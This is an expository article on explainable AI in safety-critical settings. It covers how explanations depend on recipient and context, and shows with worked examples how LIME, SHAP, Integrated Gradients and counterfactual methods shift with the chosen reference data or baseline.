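# Context-sensitive explanation of AI decisions in safety-critical systems

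## What it means for an explanation to fit its context

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An early example is MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections using hand-written rules and could list the rules behind a given diagnosis. A modern neural network instead learns a very large number of numerical parameters from data. Its developers can read every parameter and still be unable to tell, in terms a person could follow, why a particular input led to a particular output. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. According to *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021), explanation methods become important once a system is too complex or too opaque for people to oversee unaided.

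Opacity is a particular worry in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Suppose an automated car is carrying one passenger down a city street at 50 km/h. Its vision software, a neural network, classifies a shape between two parked vans as a person about to step into the road, and the car brakes hard. The shape is a life-size cardboard figure outside a shop. The driver behind reacts too late and hits the car. Three people want to know why it braked. The passenger wants to know whether to stay in the car. A remote operator, who watches a fleet of such cars, has to decide whether this one may drive on. Some weeks later, an accident investigator has to establish what went wrong and whether it could happen again.

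An explanation of this one braking decision is a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, such as how it treats half-hidden figures and in what light it tends to misidentify them. The passenger and the operator need a local explanation, while the investigator needs both kinds, because a one-off error and a recurring weakness need different fixes. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) notes that few studies have compared the two. It cites one by co-author Alam, in which local explanations raised people's immediate satisfaction with decisions and global explanations affected how well people thought they understood the system by the end.

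Explanations also differ in their origin. If a model is simple enough, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, the explanation is built in, because a person can follow the model itself. For an opaque model, engineers add a separate explanation method afterwards. Many such methods produce a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For a camera image, the result is usually a heat map, which can be made by covering parts of the image in turn and recording how much the output changes each time. Because an added explanation simplifies the model, its faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually produced the decision, is open to question. A heat map that highlights the cardboard figure's outline may be accurate, or it may leave out that the gap between the vans mattered just as much.

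### From information to explanation

A heat map is an explanation only if it explains something to someone, and many researchers never say what that requires. The review *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) covers 105 studies, only 56 of which define explainability, even implicitly. Philosophers have debated what an explanation is since at least 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and prior conditions. On that account it makes no difference who hears the explanation, whereas most later theories take the listener into account. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) lists five contemporary theories and classes four as pragmatic, meaning that they treat explaining as an act between people with purposes.

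*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives two reasons for the pragmatic side. First, people understand a "why" question against a set of alternatives, which changes with the situation. A passenger who asks "Why did the car brake?" probably wants to know why it braked instead of carrying on. An investigator who asks after another car has run into it wants to know why it braked hard instead of gently. Researchers use the term "contrastive explanation" for an answer that compares what happened with a named alternative. Second, an explanation's value depends on what its receiver already knows. A passenger who was reading would find "Person detected ahead" very useful, but one who was watching the road would learn almost nothing from it.

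Software engineers have tried to define this strictly enough to write requirements from the definitions. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) proposed that a representation of some information explains a thing to a target group if and only if processing the representation makes any representative member of the group understand that thing. Their example is a navigation system that sends a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a radio message about an accident. The raw message log contains the reason and would satisfy an engineer. The average driver could not understand it, so for drivers it is not an explanation, whereas an accident symbol on the map might be one. Separating the information from its representation also lets Bohlender and Köhl distinguish faithful explanations, which carry true and relevant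 information about what they explain, from made-up stories. Their definition requires actual understanding, so a representation that only makes recipients feel they understand does not count as an explanation.

On this account, a system is explainable if there is some means of producing such explanations for a given group about a given matter, so "this car is explainable" is incomplete without saying to whom and about what. The means can be another system or a person, so a printed manual counts. A system that produces the explanations itself is self-explainable. The 2026 review is stricter and reserves that term for systems that explain their behaviour while running, and only 24 of its 105 studies meet that test.

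This definition leaves out context, which Bohlender and Köhl mention as a possible extension because a complicated matter may be explainable in one setting but not in another where time is short. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019), which both men also worked on, does include context in its definition. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) keeps it in a definition derived from 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, August 2026) compares the earlier definitions and combines them into the fullest version.

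| Definition | What the explanation does | For whom | Context | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlender and Köhl | makes them understand | any representative member of a target group | only as a possible extension | none |
| Köhl and colleagues | makes them understand one aspect of the matter | any representative member of a target group | one | none |
| Chazette and colleagues | enables them to understand | an addressee | one | none |
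| Leue and colleagues | contributes to their understanding | a representative of a target group | two, one for each system involved | yes |

In emergencies, the only usable definition is the weaker one, which requires an explanation to contribute to understanding rather than to *make* someone understand. No passenger comes to understand the car's decision from a spoken "person ahead" during the braking, so the stronger definition would exclude it. Under the weaker one, those two words qualify as an explanation, and so does each further message that adds to them. Leue and colleagues chose the weaker verb because they regard explaining as an exchange that seldom ends with one piece of information.

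The goal, a concept from earlier work by Schwammberger, is what the explanation should achieve for the people who receive it. A message meant to keep a passenger in their seat may differ in content from one meant to restore their confidence in the car. The definition does not specify whose goal it is, so a manufacturer's aim of getting customers to accept the car also counts.

An explanation is information that helps a member of a target group understand something in a particular context and for a particular goal.

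### The context of the decision and the context of the explanation

Three of the definitions in the table use one context or none. Leue and colleagues use two, because the system that gives the explanation may not be the one whose behaviour is being explained, and the two may operate in different places and at different times. The decision context is the situation in which the AI made its decision, which in the example includes the parked vans, the cardboard figure, the speed, and the car following close behind. The explanation context is the situation in which the recipient gets the explanation, including their task, time and workload. The braking has one decision context and three explanation contexts: a back seat a few seconds later, a control room with other cars on the screens, and an office weeks afterwards.

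Separating the decision context from the explanation context clarifies what "fitting an explanation to its context" can mean. The decision context supplies what there is to report, and nothing can change it once the car has stopped. Choices about length, detail, form and timing belong to the explanation context, so an engineer who shortens the message for the passenger does not change why the car braked. The distinction also matters in practice, because the investigator's explanation is possible only if somebody arranged in advance for the car to record the decision context.

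*Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs* (Patel, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people, including drivers, pedestrians, first responders, lawyers and AI developers, about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot disengaged shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Patel concluded that an explanation has to be technically accurate, but that its adequacy depends mainly on the recipient's context and what they intend to do with it. Such interviews record what people want to be told, but they don't show whether people would have acted better if they had been told it.

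Timing also follows from the two contexts. Leue and colleagues distinguish explanations by whether the time of the explanation, *t*<sub>E</sub>, is before the time of the event it explains, *t*<sub>X</sub> (*t*<sub>E</sub> < *t*<sub>X</sub>), during it (*t*<sub>E</sub> = *t*<sub>X</sub>) or after it (*t*<sub>E</sub> > *t*<sub>X</sub>). They call explanations before the event "ante-hoc" and those after it "post-hoc". These terms can be confusing because most of the XAI literature uses "ante-hoc" for explanations built into a model and "post-hoc" for explanations added to it. For example, a heat map that appears while the car is still braking is post-hoc in the usual sense but not in theirs.

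A car that brakes from 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 1.7 seconds, after 12 metres. An explanation given during braking can therefore be only a tone, or a word or two. The car can explain the stop beforehand only if it can foresee the cause, such as roadworks ahead, or if the explanation is general, such as a notice at the start of the trip that the car may stop sharply for people near the kerb.

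### Nine requirements

From their definitions and from earlier lists, Leue and colleagues distilled nine requirements, all of them subordinate to the general one that the system be explainable to some target group:

1. Producibility: the explaining system has a means of producing explanations.
2. Understandability: the information contributes to the understanding of any representative member of the group.
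3. Presentation: the recipient can take in its form, such as text, sound or image.
4. Content: the recipient can interpret what it means.
5. Correctness: the explanation follows from provably correct models of the system and its context.
6. Goodness: the explanation is correct and also measurably helps the recipient to understand.
7. Timing: the system should be able to shift the explanation before, during or after the event.
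8. Scope: the system should be able to switch between local and global information.
9. Modelability: it is possible to model the recipient, the context, the explained system and the explanation itself.

Correctness is the hardest requirement to meet. Leue and colleagues argue that an explanation can be completely correct if it is drawn from the models engineers used to build the software, though they grant that any model of the system's surroundings is idealised. This is plausible for a traffic-light controller with a written specification, but not for the car's vision network, because nobody has a provably correct account of why it classified cardboard as a person. Leue and colleagues still include correctness and measurable benefit in their definition of an explanation. Under that stricter definition, most current explanations of neural networks would not count as explanations, and nobody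 could tell whether a message was one before measuring its effect. The weaker definition is better to work with because it treats faithfulness and benefit as qualities an explanation may have or lack, and so allows for bad explanations.

The requirements on timing and scope favour systems that adjust themselves. Leue and colleagues support this with two imagined scenes at a city junction. In one, a traffic management system tells the passenger of an automated car about a new route before she has noticed any delay. In the other, it sends an ambulance driver, at his request, a route through the junction with live pictures so that he can check it. They conclude that presentation and timing have to adapt to the recipient at run time. The scenes do not quite establish this, because the passenger and the driver have different roles, and a designer could have prepared a separate format for each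 in advance.

### What counts as context

So far "context" has meant whatever surrounds the decision or the recipient, but anyone building or testing a system needs to know what the word includes. The definition most people start from comes from research on mobile computing. In *Understanding and Using Context*, Dey (2001) found that earlier definitions either listed examples, such as location and nearby people, or gave a synonym, such as "environment", and that neither kind helped developers decide whether something new counted as context. Dey defines context as any information that can characterise the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application, including the user and the application themselves. For an electronic guide to indoor tours, for example, the visitor's companions are context because they may affect which sites are of interest,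 but the weather is not because it makes no difference indoors.

Applied to the car, this definition covers a great deal, including the passenger's gaze, the light, the number of vehicles in the operator's queue and the phone in the passenger's hand. Developers who use it can describe the situation, but they still have to decide which parts of the description an explanation needs. A newer definition, written for XAI in 2024 as part of the SAGE framework (setting, audience, goals and ethics), limits context to the information the explanation system needs to satisfy the goals, usability requirements and ethical expectations of its audience. The length of the queue counts as context for an operator, who cannot use a long message with nine other cars waiting, but not for the investigator. Under this definition, context can also change as the recipient learns and asks for different things. However,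 the definition is somewhat circular, because developers have to know what would satisfy the recipient before they can say what the context is, and in a new system they often find that out last.

Both definitions still treat context as facts that a system can hold. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, Dourish (2004) rejected this view and four assumptions behind it: that context is information software can store, that designers can define its contents in advance, that those contents stay the same from one occasion to the next, and that context is separate from the activity within it. Dourish argued that things become context by being relevant to an activity, that what is relevant shifts as the activity proceeds and differs between occasions, and that the people involved produce the context through what they do. For example, when two people are discussing a book, their location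 is background until one of them remarks that the place is too public, and it then becomes the subject of their conversation.

Something similar could happen in the control room. The operator reads that the car braked for a person on the left, sees on the camera that the person is a cardboard figure, and wonders how long the shop leaves it out. Nobody had listed the shop's opening hours as a contextual fact, but they now determine whether every car in the fleet will brake at that spot until evening.

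Dourish considered the two accounts of context incompatible, and as theories they may be. In practice, how useful each one is depends on how much time the recipient has. An investigator can ask follow-up questions, which comes close to the interactive process described in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), where person and system construct the explanation together. A passenger in a braking car has no time to ask questions, so the system must already have the information it needs to fit the message to that passenger. The ninth requirement of Leue and colleagues presupposes that this information is available beforehand, as stored facts or sensor readings.

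### What safety-critical work adds

Chazette and colleagues describe context as arising from the interaction of a person, a system, a task and an environment, with time pressure and stakes among the likely influences on it. In safety-critical work, time pressure and high stakes tend to occur together. Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021), in *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, argue from examples in automated homes that people need an explanation more as an action becomes more costly, more complex or less familiar. Hard braking for no visible reason meets all three conditions, so the need for an explanation peaks when the recipient, under time pressure, can take in the least.

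Users' attention is limited, as is their time. Chazette and colleagues list safety among the qualities that explanations can improve, but add that an explanation may distract its user in a critical situation. Mueller and colleagues report that in a simulated diagnosis system, explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or the diagnosis was changing. If this holds more widely, explanations saved for calmer moments to avoid distracting users would have little effect on their trust or satisfaction.

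Relying on an AI too much or too little is harmful. An operator can let a car proceed when it has misread the road, or can hold one that was right to stop and leave it standing in traffic. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes people more willing to agree with the system leads them to override it wrongly less often, but also to follow it wrongly more often.

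Whether an explanation fits its context also depends on the listener's training. Controllers, pilots and anaesthetists learn fixed vocabularies and procedures, so they can understand from a short code what a passenger would need a paragraph to follow. Training can also provide part of the explanation in advance. An operator who already knows that the cars mistake cardboard figures for people needs only a picture to understand what happened. Such knowledge becomes less reliable under strain, though. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write that the knowledge a team must share to coordinate includes each member's time pressure, fatigue and competing priorities, and that machines should be held to the same rules as human team members.

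Finally, the right explanation depends on whether the recipient approves each output or supervises many. An operator who must approve every restart of a stopped car needs to know whether it is safe to go on, and the car blocks the road while the operator reads. An operator who supervises thirty cars must first decide which one to look at, so an otherwise excellent explanation about one car can be a nuisance because it takes attention from the other twenty-nine.

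### Four views

Nearly everyone in this literature agrees that the recipient matters. They disagree about how far an explanation should bend to the recipient, and when.

One view is that everyone should get the same faithful explanation. Why a vehicle braked is a matter of fact, so the passenger, operator and investigator should all be able to see the same account. Separate versions may contradict one another, and each is another chance to leave out something inconvenient.

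People who favor fixing the explanation at design time accept that recipients differ, but think designers can study the differences beforehand. The designers interview passengers, operators and investigators, make a version for each role, and test each one before the car goes on the road. The format then stays the same, so users can learn it and assessors can examine it.

Roles are too coarse for those who want explanations to adapt while the system runs. The same operator may need a different explanation at the start of a quiet shift than at the end of a bad one. A system that can estimate the operator's workload, attention or prior knowledge could adjust the length, form or timing of its explanations.

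The remaining view is that no explanation should be given at the moment of decision. The passenger can't use one in those 1.7 seconds, and an operator who has to act needs a clear alarm and a practised response. Explanations should come before the trip, in training and instructions, and afterwards, when someone has time to read them.

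## The case for one faithful explanation for everyone

People who want one explanation for everyone hold that it should depend only on the model and the input, not on the recipient. In symbols, the explanation is E(f, x), where f is the model and x is the input. Recipients could still read it at different times and skip different parts.

The main practical advantage of giving everyone the same explanation is that other people can check it. An investigator who has the model and the stored camera frame can recompute the explanation and should get the same result. If a second car brakes outside the same shop a month later, the investigator can compare the two explanations and know that any difference comes from the models or the images. To reproduce an explanation that a system tailored to its recipient, the investigator would also need a record of what the system had estimated about that person.

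A single account also gives some protection to people whose interests differ from the provider's. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, separate cooperative settings, such as a company building a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may contest it. In an adversarial setting, the provider has no incentive to reveal how the model works. Because explanation methods for opaque models allow many explanations, the provider can pick a convenient one without anyone noticing. The braking car moves from a cooperative setting to an adversarial one within a day. While it stands in the road, everyone wants it to move on safely. Once the driver behind claims damages, the manufacturer would prefer an explanation that mentions a human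 outline to one that mentions a known weakness with cardboard. A single account limits the manufacturer to one such choice, although Bordt and colleagues do not think it would solve this problem and consider these explanation methods unsuitable for adversarial settings altogether.

Testing is also simpler when each decision has only one explanation to check for faithfulness. Bove, Laugel and colleagues argue in *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) that developers should assess faithfulness before any other quality, partly because they can do so without recruiting users.

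Some evidence also suggests that recipients differ less than designers suppose. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people review online comments that a classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the ten most influential words highlighted. They recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and the trait of openness were related to how well people actually understood the explanations. However, all the participants had the same role and task, so the study counts against tailoring explanations to personality but does not show how much a passenger's needs differ from an investigator's.

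Few researchers state outright that everyone should get the same explanation, but most use methods that produce this result. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) wrote in *Why Should I Trust You?* that interpretability depends on the audience and that explanation length could vary with what a user can handle, but they kept the length constant in their experiments. Ten years later, Stefanowski (2026) still found in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that current methods lean too far towards developers' perspective, so the explanation everyone gets is often one that suits the people who built the model.

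### Interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin comes closest to explicitly defending a single faithful explanation for everyone. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that developers should build models that people can read directly when the stakes are high, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones.

If an added explanation matched an opaque model completely, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the opaque version. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user looking at a single case cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong there.

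Agreement on outputs is not enough either, because an explanation can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS using race, among other inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS may use age and criminal history but not race, since both correlate with race in the data. If so, ProPublica found a true pattern in the scores but mistook it for how COMPAS calculates them.

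The alternative was a list of three rules that an algorithm had learned from court data in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of these, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A judge, a defendant and an auditor can all read the same three rules, and because the rules are the model itself, there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to it.

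Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on the same data, while the ability to interpret the results and correct the data improved it significantly. Rudin therefore proposed a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that black boxes would then rarely qualify.

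The evidence is good for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, but much weaker for the braking car, whose input is millions of pixels. Rudin holds that developers can build some forms of interpretability into vision networks without losing accuracy, but such a network is still much harder to follow than three rules on a page. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports the opposing argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The two positions conflict less than they seem, because Rudin's rule permits a black box wherever it performs better.

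A readable model can still yield a poor explanation. Suppose the three rules predict an arrest for a 30-year-old with five priors. Someone reading down the list would report that the person is not a male of 18 to 20, is not aged 21 to 23 with two or three priors, and has more than three priors. Only the last condition matters, because anyone with more than three priors gets the same prediction. *No silver bullet*, a reply to the case for interpretable models, argues that explanations read off by hand can contain any number of irrelevant conditions, and that software should compute the shortest correct ones even for decision trees and rule lists. Rudin calls interpretability domain-specific and does not claim that one readable form suits all recipients. An interpretable model ensures that the explanation is true, but some recipients may still be unable to use it.

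### LIME

If a model is opaque, developers need a separate method to explain its decisions, and each of the main methods requires a choice that neither the model nor the input determines.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. To explain a classified photograph, the software divides it into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple linear model that predicts the outputs from which patches were visible. The patches with the largest weights form the explanation. Formally, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

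L(f, g, π<sub>x</sub>) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of patches. The term π<sub>x</sub> defines "near". It gives a copy z the weight exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A small σ makes only close copies count.

The width of the neighbourhood can reverse the explanation. Suppose a hospital model's risk score falls by 0.01 for each extra heartbeat per minute up to 70, because a very slow heart is dangerous, and rises by 0.04 for each beat above 70. The patient's heart rate is 65. A straight line fitted to cases between 60 and 70 slopes down by 0.01 per beat, so a faster heart appears to lower the risk. A line fitted to cases spread evenly from 40 to 90 slopes up by about 0.008 per beat, so a faster heart appears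 to raise it. Each line is the best linear fit to its own neighbourhood. Nothing in the model or the patient determines which neighbourhood is right, and a doctor who sees only "heart rate: raises risk" cannot know that someone chose one.

### SHAP and its background data

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) seems closer to the ideal, because it comes with a proof of uniqueness. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on a method from game theory for dividing a joint payout fairly among players. Here the players are the model's inputs and the payout is its output. The method reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order. For input i out of d inputs, the SHAP value is

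φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the output when the model "knows" only the inputs in S.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to split a model's output into a sum of contributions that has three properties. The contributions and a base value add up to the output, an absent input contributes zero, and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. The proof assumes that v, the function that assigns a value to each subset of the inputs, is already fixed, so it supports one explanation for everyone only if everyone uses the same v. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from other cases, called the background data, and the choice of those cases is part of v.

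An invented example shows the effect. A hospital computes a risk score from heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen:

risk = 0.02 × heart rate + 0.10 × lactate

A patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate of 3 scores 2.5. If we treat a linear model's inputs as independent, the SHAP value of an input is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the background average.

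| Background data | Average heart rate and lactate | Score at those averages | SHAP value of heart rate | SHAP value of lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward patients | 80 and 1 | 1.70 | 0.02 × (110 − 80) = +0.60 | 0.10 × (3 − 1) = +0.20 |
| Intensive-care patients | 105 and 3.5 | 2.45 | 0.02 × (110 − 105) = +0.10 | 0.10 × (3 − 3.5) = −0.05 |

In each row, the two SHAP values add up exactly to the gap between the patient's score and the score at the averages. Yet lactate raises the score in one row and lowers it in the other, even though the patient and the model are the same. If the software takes its background data from the patient's current unit, the bar for lactate changes colour when the patient moves to intensive care.

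The two rows are consistent because the patient's lactate is high for a ward and slightly low for intensive care. Someone who reads −0.05 without its reference could wrongly conclude that a lactate of 3 is protective, when a higher lactate always raises this score.

The effect also occurs outside linear formulas. *VARSHAP* (2025) compared explanations of the same data point under two datasets that differed only far from that point. SHAP gave one of the two inputs a positive value under the first dataset and a negative value under the second, while LIME's values were more consistent.

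Software can fill the gaps by drawing the missing values independently of the known ones, or only from cases that resemble the patient in the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call these the interventional and conditional versions and note that they agree only if the inputs are independent of one another. Heart rate and lactate are not independent, since both tend to rise in very sick patients. Sarpong and Commey argue that reporting "the" SHAP value without naming the version leaves it unclear which quantity is meant.

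The conditional version can even credit an input that the model never uses. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves this for a model whose output g(B) depends on one input, B, while a second input, R, is merely present in the data. With two inputs, the general formula reduces to

φ<sub>R</sub> = ½ × ( E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)] )

which is half the difference between the average output for cases that share this value of R and the average output overall. Imagine that R is the bay in which a patient lies. In a hospital that keeps its sickest patients in the bay nearest the nurses, that bay gets a positive value. In one that uses the same bay for people about to go home, it gets a negative value, although the model ignores bays in both. This is the error that Rudin attributed to ProPublica, now built into a method.

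The interventional version assigns zero to inputs the model doesn't use, but it runs the model on combinations of values that no real patient has. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer exploits this by training a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate, so that the explanations look harmless.

Random sampling adds to the variation. Exact SHAP values are feasible for models made of decision trees, but for most others the software samples the background data, often 100 cases at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that kept the model and the input fixed and repeated the calculation five times with fresh samples. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. The rankings were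 much more stable on two smaller datasets, where the usual top input stayed first in about 96% of runs.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines which cases the software draws, gives everyone the same explanation, but only because everyone gets the same draw. Condensing the background data into a few typical cases also makes runs agree. But when Hwang and colleagues did this on the large credit dataset, the three top-ranked inputs often differed markedly from those computed with the full training data. Reproducibility, a main attraction of a single explanation, is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

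### Heat maps

For images, the background usually shrinks to a single picture called the baseline. One widely used method, Integrated Gradients, starts from the baseline, fades gradually into the real image and measures along the way how sensitive the output is to each pixel. As *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it, the value for pixel i is

IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

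where x is the image, x′ the baseline, F the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The values add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the map divides the difference between two outputs.

A common baseline is a black image. The first factor in the formula is then zero for every black pixel in the photograph. If the cardboard figure outside the shop wears a black suit, the map leaves the suit blank however much the network relied on it. With a white baseline, the map can highlight the suit. An investigator who sees the first map could conclude that the network had reacted to the face and hands.

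*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how much the baseline matters on 500 photographs. On a faithfulness score where higher is better, Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. A variant that fades in coarse shapes before fine detail scored between 0.314 and 0.345 on all three, so a better method can make the choice of baseline matter much less. Sarpong and Commey advise against black baselines for images in general. The standard method's scores support that advice, but the variant did best with black.

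The choice of baseline can also change the sign of an attribution. In a synthetic test with two inputs, *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) found only positive values with a baseline that resembled the data, and a mix of positive and negative values with one that did not. It recommends using a realistic case on the boundary between two of the model's decisions as the baseline. Other researchers average over many baselines. According to *FRInGe* (2026), averaging makes the attribution maps more stable and less dependent on any one baseline, but someone still has to choose the set of baselines.

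### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. It needs no background average, and a patient or passenger can follow it without understanding the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed using these explanations for automated decisions and described the ideal one as the smallest change that produces the other result. It also acknowledged that many counterfactuals are possible and that the right measure of "smallest" depends on the case.

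The same patient's risk score of 2.5 would set off an alarm that sounds above 2.3. The score would drop to 2.3 if the heart rate were 100 instead of 110, or if the lactate were 1 instead of 3. To compare these changes, software commonly divides each one by how much that input typically varies in the data, and the explanation names the input with the smaller result. If heart rate typically varies by 15 and lactate by 0.5 on the ward, the results are 0.67 and 4, so the explanation names heart rate. If lactate typically varies by 4 in intensive care and heart rate still varies by 15, lactate's result falls to 0.5, so the explanation names lactate. The explanation again depends on the background data, because they set the scale for comparing the changes.

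*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists this scaling among several assumptions that users easily overlook. Another is that a change in an input corresponds to a sensible action a person can take. In the example, a drug that slows the heart would silence the alarm but might not treat the infection that caused it.

Recent work has described the variety of counterfactual explanations but has not removed it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types, each satisfying a different set of formal conditions. Some give necessary reasons, which are short but may not exist for a given case. The rest give sufficient reasons, which always exist, though there may be very many of them. Stefanowski reports that even closely related algorithms produce clearly different counterfactuals for the same case, and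 suggests generating several and discarding any that is worse than another on every criterion.

A contrastive explanation depends on the alternative named in the question. "Why did the network report a person instead of an empty gap?" and "Why a person instead of a cyclist?" concern the same camera frame, but the figure's height might answer the first and the absence of wheels the second. If the question doesn't name an alternative, the designer has to choose one. Some methods barely change the explanation when the alternative changes. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Such a map shows which parts of the image influenced the network but cannot explain why it produced one label rather than the other.

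### Contextual Importance and Utility

One method has context in its name. Contextual Importance and Utility goes back to Kary Främling's doctoral thesis on choosing a waste disposal site in France from more than 3,000 candidates, a decision that the authorities had to justify to local residents. Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar (2020), in *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility*, define two numbers for each input:

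Contextual Importance = (Cmax − Cmin) / (absmax − absmin)

Contextual Utility = (out − Cmin) / (Cmax − Cmin)

Cmin and Cmax are the lowest and highest outputs the model gives when the software varies this one input and holds the others at their actual values. The full range of the output runs from absmin to absmax, and "out" is the output for the actual case. Importance is the share of the full range that lies between Cmin and Cmax. Utility is how far "out" lies along the range from Cmin to Cmax.

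"Context" here means the fixed values of the other inputs, so it depends on the decision and not on who reads the explanation. Anjomshoae and colleagues give the example that a coat's warmth matters more in cold weather, whoever is asking. They do allow the wording to vary with the user, since the vocabulary lies outside the model. Similarly, a language model can reword SHAP values without recalculating them.

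The method compares the patient with a range of possible values, so it does not need an average patient. If heart rate can run from 40 to 180 and lactate from 0 to 15, the risk score can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 5.1. With heart rate fixed at 110, varying lactate moves the score from 2.2 to 3.7. The importance of lactate is 1.5/4.3, or 0.35, and its utility is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2, which places this patient's lactate near the harmless end. If the designer sets the top of the lactate range at 5, because few patients exceed it, the importance falls to 0.15 and the utility rises to 0.6, which places the same lactate in the upper half. Neither number can turn negative, but a display that translates utility into words could change from "low" to "fairly high".

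### Fixing and declaring the reference

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature attribution depends on assumptions. The methods compute something closer to E(f, x, r), where r is a reference, which can be a neighbourhood, a background dataset, a baseline, an alternative or a range.

Supporters of a single explanation can reasonably reply that the reference can be fixed and declared. If every display states "compared with the average patient on the general wards", the +0.2 for lactate is true whoever reads it, and anyone with the ward data can recompute it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what to declare, including the reference, the way of filling gaps, the number of samples and the known weaknesses of the method. In their one-paragraph worked example for a credit model, they declare 1,000 reference cases from the training data and warn that two of the inputs, income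 and the ratio of debt to income, are correlated.

A declared reference can also be chosen sensibly. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains why a network classified a microscope slide as containing a tumour, and takes its baseline from slides without one. A pathologist wants to know what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, and this baseline suits that question far better than a black image would.

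Declaring the reference does not stop a manufacturer from choosing one that favors it. In the adversarial settings that Bordt and colleagues describe, the manufacturer could compute the heat map with several references after the crash, publish the most flattering result and honestly declare the reference it used. To prevent this, the reference has to be chosen before the crash, preferably by someone other than the manufacturer.

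One reference group also doesn't serve every purpose. A ward nurse deciding whether to call for help needs to know that a patient's lactate is high for the ward, while an intensive-care doctor deciding whom to see first needs to know that it is typical for intensive care. If the hospital shows both of them only the ward comparison, the doctor gets a true explanation that answers the nurse's question but not the doctor's.

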